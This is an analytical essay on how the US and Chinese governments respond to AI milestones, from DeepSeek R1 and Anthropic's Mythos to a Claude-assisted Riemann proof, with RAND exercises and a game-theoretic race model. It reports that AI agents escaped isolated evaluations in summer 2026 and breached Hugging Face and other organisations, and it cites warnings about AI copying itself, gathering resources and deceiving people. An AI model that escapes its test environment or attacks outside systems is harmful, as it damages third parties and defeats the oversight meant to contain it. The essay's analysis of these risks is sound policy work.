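The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download on 20 January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's best public model at the time in mathematics and programming. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) puts the computing power R1 needed at about an eleventh of what leading American tools used. Outsiders could test the model's answers within hours, but they depended largely on DeepSeek's own figures for the cost of training.

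A week after the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump said it was a wake-up call for American industry.

The largest American commitments of January 2025 came before the alarm over R1. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years, with Trump's support. On 23 January Trump ordered his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI. Both were clearly in preparation before R1 came out, and the stock market did not react until 27 January. In 1958, by contrast, the United States created its new agencies after Sputnik.

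Restrictions on access changed more visibly. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. This extended a policy dating from October 2022, but the government relented within months. By November 2026 it was licensing some sales of the more powerful H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Defenders of these export controls took DeepSeek's success as a sign that China would be even further ahead with better chips, while critics took it as a sign that the controls had failed to stop China.

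For Beijing, the release was good news about a domestic company. Within weeks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The government's annual work report then repeated the previous year's "AI+" initiative, a policy for applying AI throughout the economy.

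In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money was for the whole industry, including chips, robotics and new materials. The bank had probably prepared most of the plan before R1 came out, and the release gave Beijing more confidence in a policy it already had.

### Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software automatically. The company gave it to selected users instead of releasing it publicly. Some American organisations could try Mythos but Chinese ones could not, so governments learned about it in different ways.

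According to Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*, a Macedonian account of a speech Xi gave in July, the American government had abruptly withdrawn access to a class of Anthropic's models a month earlier because of security concerns. The government treated even an American company's technology as dangerous to leave in circulation.

China's response came closer to mobilization. A September Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) said that Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. One of them, Z.ai, said in August that it had done so. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. Beijing was also considering limits on access to some leading models, apparently foreigners' access to Chinese ones, even as Xi promoted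 open AI abroad.

Chinese officials could act on Mythos without first settling any argument about AGI, because the model threatened computer systems they were responsible for and belonged to a rival. They had no access to it, so they were like a government hearing about a foreign weapon, except that the maker had announced it. Their concern shows that limited access can be enough to alarm a government when a capability is specific and the danger is close.

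The state's own commitment is less clear. The Journal reported pressure on companies, which requires very little of a government. Z.ai's statement was also a claim about its own product. If it was accurate, China caught up on this one capability within months, without anything resembling a crash programme.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into real computer systems during tests that should have kept them isolated. OpenAI found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, later counted about 700 taking part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

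These were unplanned demonstrations. The victims and outside investigators could examine what the agents had done, so the evidence did not come only from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic responded before governments did, by pausing some of their training and testing.

Trump's first public reaction was dismissive. After several leading executives called for slower AI development in September, he telephoned a conference in Los Angeles and said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He said that people attacking AI were helping those who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. Although the incidents were public and well documented, he could still deny that they mattered.

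Other parts of the American government were more active. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the leading companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, so the order of the public announcements wrongly suggests that the incident prompted it.

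### Programmes and labels in Washington

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order compares to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform for research with AI. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

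The Genesis Mission has a responsible department, a task and deadlines, and it fits the definition of an exploratory programme. But an executive order can't appropriate money, and much of this one reorganises machines and laboratories the department already had. The mission aims to speed up science with AI, and its stated tasks don't include building AGI. Trump signed the order ten months after DeepSeek's release and before Mythos or the incidents.

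On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. The accord is a small step towards controlling the technology, but it doesn't count as mobilization because it doesn't commit the government to building anything.

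In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The force has a senior official in charge, as the Uranium Committee did in 1939. It will become a programme only if it also gets staff, money and power over other departments, as Beria's Special Committee did.

The administration has continued to restrict access to advanced chips. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences before supplying such chips to customers there. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* explains that the rule is meant to stop China from renting computing power abroad. The immediate background was an alleged espionage case involving Nvidia, and no new AI model triggered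 the rule.

| Event | What it showed, and to whom | Main government response | Was the response already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo, 2016–17** | Machine superiority at Go, to a mass audience | China: faster development, as a national plan | Largely; AI was a state priority by July 2015 |
| **DeepSeek R1, January 2025** | A cheap, capable Chinese model, to anyone who downloaded it | United States: restricted access. China: more support for applying AI | Mostly, in both countries |
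| **Mythos, 2026** | Automatic discovery of security flaws, to selected users | United States: restricted access. China: pressure on companies to match it | The pressure to match Mythos was new; the wider effort to catch up was not |
| **Agent incidents, summer 2026** | AI agents breaking into real systems, to victims, investigators and then the public | United States: inquiries and a voluntary accord | Partly; the trade commission's inquiry came first |

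None of these events led either government to start a crash programme. In the United States, one reason may be that companies were already spending on that scale. By ChinaTalk's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested about $206 billion in 2024, and they have since spent far more. The Manhattan Project's three crash years cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Roosevelt had to pay for the bomb because no company would have built it, whereas Trump can have rapid AI development without much public money, provided that he leaves the companies alone.

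This makes restraint politically harder, and Trump has moved towards it only in words. In an interview in November he said he did not "mind guardrails". Financial Express reports that he was ready to work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. The change in Congress therefore explains his new tone at least as well as anything an AI system had done. Days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" of superintelligence, the word he now uses for AI in general.

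### The case that Beijing favours applications

A convincing demonstration could change China's policy a great deal if its leaders do not expect AGI soon, but would change it less if they are already working towards AGI. Analysts disagree about which is true, partly because they give different weight to official documents, budgets and the ambitions of Chinese companies.

Much of the argument is about the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body below its Standing Committee, used the phrase at a meeting in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that a later article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to that meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with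 specialised AI, without mentioning machines that could outthink people.

China's spending fits this modest reading. When the industry ministry made "AGI" a funding priority, it described data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. It also grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The Believer answers that American export controls denied China the chips for larger clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused data centres, when a government in a hurry would have concentrated them.

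ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic in the debate, mainly because it found no sign of a central AGI project or of senior officials who expected AGI soon. Its conclusion applied to early 2025, and the newsletter warned that this might change.

Later evidence still shows a strong interest in applications. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a goal of putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. He counts 52 mentions of AI in China's March 2026 Five-Year Plan, about five times as many as in the previous plan. He links the emphasis to an ageing population, weak domestic demand and inferior chips. A government with those problems has good reason to prefer robots, which can make up for a shortage of young workers within a few years, to a distant breakthrough.

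### The case that AGI is already central

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that applications and AGI support each other in Chinese policy. Applications bring growth and political support now, while basic research keeps open the possibility of controlling AGI later. It traces the idea from the 2017 plan, which called for research into AI that generalises well, to a 2018 Politburo session where Xi urged scientists to enter AI's unexplored frontier. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

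Local governments provide more direct evidence. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries supported the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set up to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. In 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems and robots. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025.

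The argument is weaker where it depends on wording. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the Chinese phrase for AGI from the 2017 plan, but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it. It also treats the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 as an AGI policy because the plan promotes AI agents and large models, but a government could want both for factories and offices without expecting human-level intelligence.

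Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, takes a position between the two. She accepts that the phrase could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but not in the 2026 Five-Year Plan. Under the plan, officials are to explore pathways to AGI and, separately, to promote general-purpose large models. Listing both would be redundant if the two phrases meant the same thing. However, AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will transform the world.

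Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems write the code and do the research that produce better AI systems. Chinese scientists tend to imagine a machine with a body, which learns by acting in the physical world and seeing the results. This route is slower, but it relies less on scarce chips and more on factories and robots, which China has in abundance. Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory attractive.

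An American demonstration of self-improving software might impress Chinese planners less than Americans expect, at least at first, because the planners could regard it as progress in programming. Western analysts who search official documents for American terms may also miss real work. Two Chinese organizations, for example, have reported such work without describing it as recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed that its system had discovered over 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

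### Leaders, ministries and laboratories

Xi has described AI in grand terms for years, but his instructions are mixed. In January 2026 he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach, the phrase China uses for efforts like its nuclear and missile programmes. At the same meeting he warned provincial governments against reckless spending because earlier enthusiasm had left data centres idle, a concern that leaders of crash programmes do not usually have.

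Xi Jinping has also begun to speak about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his address to a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI remains "always under human control". Meta.mk describes these as his clearest remarks on AI safety up to then. In the same passage, he opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, a criticism of American chip controls.

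China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. Many Western researchers have similar worries, and the regulator probably wouldn't have published the warning if it thought the idea absurd. Its 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worries more about the Party. In September he listed dangers including threats to Communist rule, critical infrastructure, data and the armed forces, particularly if foreign enemies exploit AI. When American executives called for slower development the same month, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the call as fearmongering meant to hold China back.

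The laboratories are the most ambitious. Liang said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and the founders of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have made similar statements. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told his employees that the company would work for two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. Some of this is advertising, since these companies need investors. Their engineers are often calmer than their founders, and some told the Journal that AI was still too immature to pose an existential threat soon.

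Laboratories can influence leaders over time. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo session of April 2025. The 2026 plan's list of promising fields closely follows what scientists had been proposing for two years. Qian sees this as a movement from below that is gradually reaching the country's leaders, rather than a crash programme ordered by a leader.

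### Qiushi and the talk of guardrails

In mid-November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative outlet.

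The article may overstate how far policy has moved. Some readers translate the Chinese term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI repeatedly improving itself. Others may take the article as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slower development. A milder web commentary on global AI governance, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), followed on 27 November. It describes AI as developing rapidly on its own with a very uncertain future, and calls for firm red lines. It also says governments should leave industry room to experiment, and suggests that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It does not mention an intelligence explosion or human extinction.

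Xi and Trump had discussed AI twice by then. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, as reported in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day, the two governments nevertheless announced a channel for discussing AI incidents.

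Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that neither side put that agreement in a written statement, and jacquesthibs found little more in China's brief record of the meeting. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing on at least a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

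These statements show that Xi and Trump now consider the danger worth discussing. They are poor evidence about mobilization, because they concern control of the technology, and a leader can want limits on AI in weapons while also wanting his own country to develop it first, as both men appear to.

As of the end of November, Beijing funds AGI research, names AGI in a national plan and allows official publications to discuss its dangers. But it seems to doubt that AGI will arrive soon enough to outrank its other problems. The German army judged the atomic bomb in much the same way in 1942, but Chinese companies are already building frontier models, so Beijing could speed up from a much stronger position. ChinaTalk suggested that in a speed-up the state would concentrate chips and money in a few places and change its public tone. The tone has begun to change, but the AGI effort remains spread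 among many companies, cities and institutes.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, a mathematician at Anthropic named Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Many mathematicians consider it the most important unsolved problem in their field. It concerns the zeta function, which for many values of *s* is the sum

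*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions at the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The claim was unverified for one day. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained that, in addition to the computer check, experts had to confirm that the code stated the right problem and contained no hidden assumptions.

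On 21 November two independent groups, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their check did not require trust in Anthropic or Claude. Lean checks each step with a small program called a kernel, which applies basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug.

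Few technological demonstrations have been as easy to verify as the Riemann proof. Even the Soviet test of 1949 took American scientists longer to confirm. People still argued about the proof after it was checked, because confirming the theorem did not settle what the event meant.

Some of the dispute is about whether the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count as a proof. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. No human can read this one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny. That is a reasonable standard for mathematics, but a correct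 proof shows a government what AI can do even if no one can read it.

Credit is harder to assign, because Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. He had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool" than like a machine god, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which experts were still checking. If the proof is correct, a person could solve the problem unaided, although generations of mathematicians had failed to.

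Lean could not resolve any of this, since it checks only the finished argument, not who had the ideas. The announcement did not specify which version of Claude Alpöge had used. An official estimating how soon AI could do research without people would need to know the version, how much Alpöge had guided the model, and how many attempts had failed. Only Anthropic could supply most of those facts, and it had first sold shares to the public the day before. Alpöge acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically.

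People disagree most about what the proof implies about AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, wrote that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI also considers the opposite view, that AI's skill in mathematics and programming may not extend far beyond them. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, called the result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than a related proof OpenAI had announced in October. He was judging the mathematics, so a leader who doubts that AGI is near could agree with him and still doubt it.

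Trump spoke of joint guardrails on the day the proof was announced, but he had met Xi the day before, so the proof cannot have prompted their conversation. Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. She was responding to Wang's warning, although the proof, the most verifiable AI demonstration so far, was also in the news that week.

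## Exercises, models and scenarios about AGI

No government has yet faced an event that settled whether AGI was close, so researchers have invented such events in role-playing exercises, mathematical models and written scenarios. These are poor evidence of what a real government would do, but better evidence of what its response would depend on, because people who start from the same imaginary event often reach opposite conclusions.

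### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on security, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. According to RAND, each exercise simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which must advise the president on how to respond. Rich Girven, who described the series for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a session.

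*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is almost as much as Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested in 2024. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

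The players had a secret report about a rival and a claim by a company that wanted help. They had to judge whether either was technically plausible without seeing an AGI at work. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have the staff to do so. They also wanted an agreed framework for dealing with AI companies, which could allow closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

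Players spent much of the discussion on what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These ways of speeding up private companies resemble the Genesis Mission more than the Manhattan Project.

The players disagreed about how much AGI would benefit the country that had it first. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously some options that might help American developers but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead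 in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players with the same intelligence thus made opposite recommendations, much as the MAUD report had different effects in London, Washington and Moscow.

### Why role-play cannot measure a threshold

Two Moonshots starts after several of the steps at which real warnings fail. The report has already reached senior officials, who have set aside time to discuss it, so the exercise cannot show how strong a report must be to get a meeting.

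The players also knew that RAND had written the intelligence. They could doubt China's timetable, but unlike Beria, they had no reason to fear that an enemy had planted the report to make them waste money. Their recommendations also had no consequences for them, whereas a real official who proposes spending $200 billion has to take it from someone else's budget and may lose his job if the programme fails.

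Even as a study of the players, the design cannot test whether demonstrations matter more than reports, because every group received reports. A better test would randomly assign similar groups to receive a secret report, a secret demonstration, a public claim or a public demonstration, and compare how much they were willing to spend. RAND did not set out to do this, and Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

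Other exercises have the same limits. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These conclusions rest on the facilitators' impressions of players who had come to think about AI and may be more willing than a cabinet to take it seriously.

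*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND scenario in which players respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Nine months after it was published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which allows a rough comparison. The real attack was far smaller, and the president later dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, whereas an exercise has little room for a leader who rejects its premise.

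### When a state might sprint

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that governments will hold back from pursuing AGI until they think money can buy it, and may then change course suddenly. In their terms, a research problem has a large "surface area" when many teams can work on separate parts of it at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its national income on building a nuclear weapon in 1932, it probably still would not have had one by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as isotope separation and metallurgy, that engineers could work on in parallel.

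They call the period when AGI reaches this stage a runway. A government on the runway could "sprint" by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, each of which took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. In 2020 that share came to about $80 billion a year. They propose six signs that the runway is near:

- Researchers have divided AGI into well-defined sub-problems.
- They can predict how much performance improves with more data, computing power and training time.
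- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each obstacle can proceed in parallel.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories and governments behave as if they know something, for example by suddenly seeking much more money.

Once a government decides that it could sprint, it will reason that its rival could too. Levin and Maas compare this to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They therefore expect a government to start early, even if it is unsure that the science is ready. It may start too early, as Levin and Maas think the American military research agency DARPA did in the 1980s, when it spent about $100 million a year on an attempt at AGI.

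The argument fits Roosevelt's decisions well, since he expanded the bomb project after the MAUD report made the task look manageable. It fits the German army's decision less well. In 1942 the army knew of two routes to a bomb but chose not to start a crash program, because it thought the war would end before a bomb was ready.

In 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, Levin and Maas assumed that companies could not afford a sprint. American companies now spend more than their estimate for a government sprint, so by the sixth sign company executives think they are on the runway. The government's main contributions could be permission, electricity and data, which RAND's players also proposed.

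The case for a sprint is more mixed in China, because many of its scientists favour a route to AGI through robots and physical experiments, which extra money speeds up less. If Chinese planners came to believe that software alone could reach AGI, they would see a much stronger case for a sprint, although they would still be short of chips.

### The suicide region

An economic model released in December 2025 reaches a bleaker conclusion about races already under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two governments that could each deploy an AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system works as intended and is worth *V*, of which the other side, the follower, receives a share *S*. With probability 1 − *π* it escapes control, and both sides suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are

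*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the leader, and

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D* for the follower.

A government prefers to lead whenever *L* is greater than *F*. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, which leaves the condition

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. It does affect whether deployment is worth doing at all, because *L* is positive only when

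*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

Tan calls the range between these two values of *V* the suicide region. Within it, deploying first has a negative expected payoff, but letting the rival deploy is worse. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that *V* is 60, *I* is 10, *π* is one half and the follower gets nothing:

| Loss from catastrophe, *D* | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys |
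|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | −15 | 0 |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 0 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 0 |

Deploying first is always 20 better than letting the rival do so. A warning shot that raises both governments' estimate of *D* from 30 to 100 makes both choices worse by the same amount, so it does not slow the race. It also widens the suicide region, which in this example runs from a value of 20 up to 20 + *D*. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger catastrophe does discourage a first strike because a country that holds back can expect to survive.

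If each side also believes that its own safety work is better, a warning shot speeds up the race. Each side then has a further reason to deploy first, worth *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success. Suppose a government gives its own system a 0.5 chance of working safely and its rival's 0.3. When *D* rises from 30 to 100, the advantage of deploying first grows from 26 to 40. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies already reason this way, since they justify their own work by saying that others are careless.

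### Which assumptions drive the result

Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the table's last column, which is an important omission. If each government could trust the other to wait, waiting would be worth 0. Deploying would still be better at *D* = 30, with a payoff of 5, but at *D* = 100 its payoff would be −30, and neither side would want to break a truce. A warning shot could therefore make restraint stable when it had not been before. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result, in which cooperation can hold once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas a government already in a race has to assume that its rival will keep going.

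Both models can be right about different moments. Even when a truce would be an equilibrium, racing remains one too, because a government that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first. Whether a warning shot helps then depends on whether the two sides can monitor each other. Tan expects monitoring to work while both are far from AGI. When they are close, it could backfire, because the slower side would learn that it is about to lose and have reason to release whatever it has.

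The model also assumes that a warning shot gives governments information only about *D*. An AI system that escaped from its makers would more plausibly change their estimates of *π*, the chance that deployment goes well. In the example, going first is no longer better than following once *π* falls below *I*/*V*, or one in six. Under Tan's equations, an accident could therefore stop the race if it convinced both sides that their systems would probably fail.

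The winner-takes-all assumption is just as important. At *D* = 100, if the follower could count on about 45% of the value, both governments could wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Tan suggests a treaty to share the gains and a deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice *D*, which Tan admits nobody could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help, and Tan expects a warning shot to matter if it is bad enough to make governments adopt such measures.

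As evidence that the model describes the world, Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But leaders who did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

### Three paths for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, considers what Beijing would do if a Chinese laboratory, in this scenario Z.ai, built a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. It describes three outcomes.

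In "let it rip", the company releases the model for anyone to download. Security experts discover its abilities a few days later, too late to recall it, and Beijing accepts the damage but examines later models more strictly. In "Glasswing with Chinese Characteristics", named after Anthropic's programme of limited access to Mythos, ministries and state companies use the model first to repair their own systems. Officials then delay a wider release because none wants to be blamed if something goes wrong. In the black-box scenario, the state keeps the full model for itself, gives the public a weakened version, and persuades other laboratories to give Z.ai computing power.

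Four of the writers, who use first names in the article, gave probabilities:

| Writer | Open release | Limited access | Secret state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| **Average** | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan thinks that Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce breakthroughs alone. He also expects the security services to resist giving away a powerful hacking tool. Aqib gives more weight to open release because Moonshot had just released a powerful model, Kimi K3, with no apparent scrutiny. Irene points to China's habit of secrecy. The country hid its early nuclear and missile work for years and built industrial cities in remote regions. An AI model would be easier to hide, since satellite pictures of a data centre do not show which chips it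 contains.

These forecasts cover how Beijing would handle a model it already had, so they do not estimate the chance of a crash programme. Only the black-box path resembles a crash programme, because it concentrates chips and talent under state direction. Foreigners would also be least likely to notice this path. Lily raises a credibility problem inside China, since most people with enough expertise to brief the leadership have a stake in the industry.

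The forecasts may already be out of date. Z.ai's co-founder had promised a model matching Mythos by the end of the year, and in August the company claimed to have one.

### What showing off AGI would start

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what an American victory would achieve. In his scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China and demonstrates it publicly. Xi would realise that he had made a terrible strategic mistake, declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. China would know that AGI was possible and more about how to build it, and could steal or imitate the American system. The United States would have perhaps a year to act decisively. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, share the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth. Branwen doubts that supporters of a race have chosen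 any of these options, or that a government would carry out the harsher ones.

Branwen uses Hiroshima as a precedent. The American bomb ensured that other countries would want one, and the United States had no plan for keeping its monopoly. Stalin responded roughly as Branwen expects Xi to. But the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb despite having a stolen design, and a four-year lead in AGI might be a much greater advantage than the American lead in bombs was.

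Branwen and Tan disagree about how long an advantage would last. In Tan's model, the first to deploy wins everything, and a rival who starts afterwards is too late. Branwen assumes that the rival catches up. If Branwen is right, the follower's share *S* is well above zero and the pressure to deploy first is weaker than Tan calculates. Governments may still race if they believe Tan's model.

The argument also assumes that China is not already racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear to be racing, and that American efforts to win could provoke it to start. They add that the United States might lose such a race, enter a war unintentionally, or find that neither country could control what it had built. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like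 program" to acquire AGI, so officials would already have a proposal for going faster if something alarmed them.

### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Some people who fear AGI hope for a warning shot that would make governments cautious. Tan's examples include a trading program that crashes markets, a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, and an engineered pathogen. The hope has some basis, because events can persuade people when arguments have not, as the Exxon Valdez spill did in Congress.

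David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks no warning shot is needed. The Manhattan Project and the missile decision of 1955 partly support his view, since in both cases American leaders acted on expert assessments alone. But those were decisions to build something, and stopping a programme may take stronger evidence than starting one. In the atomic, missile and space cases, no leader gave up a weapon because experts had told him it was too dangerous to make. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against his scientific advisers' recommendation.

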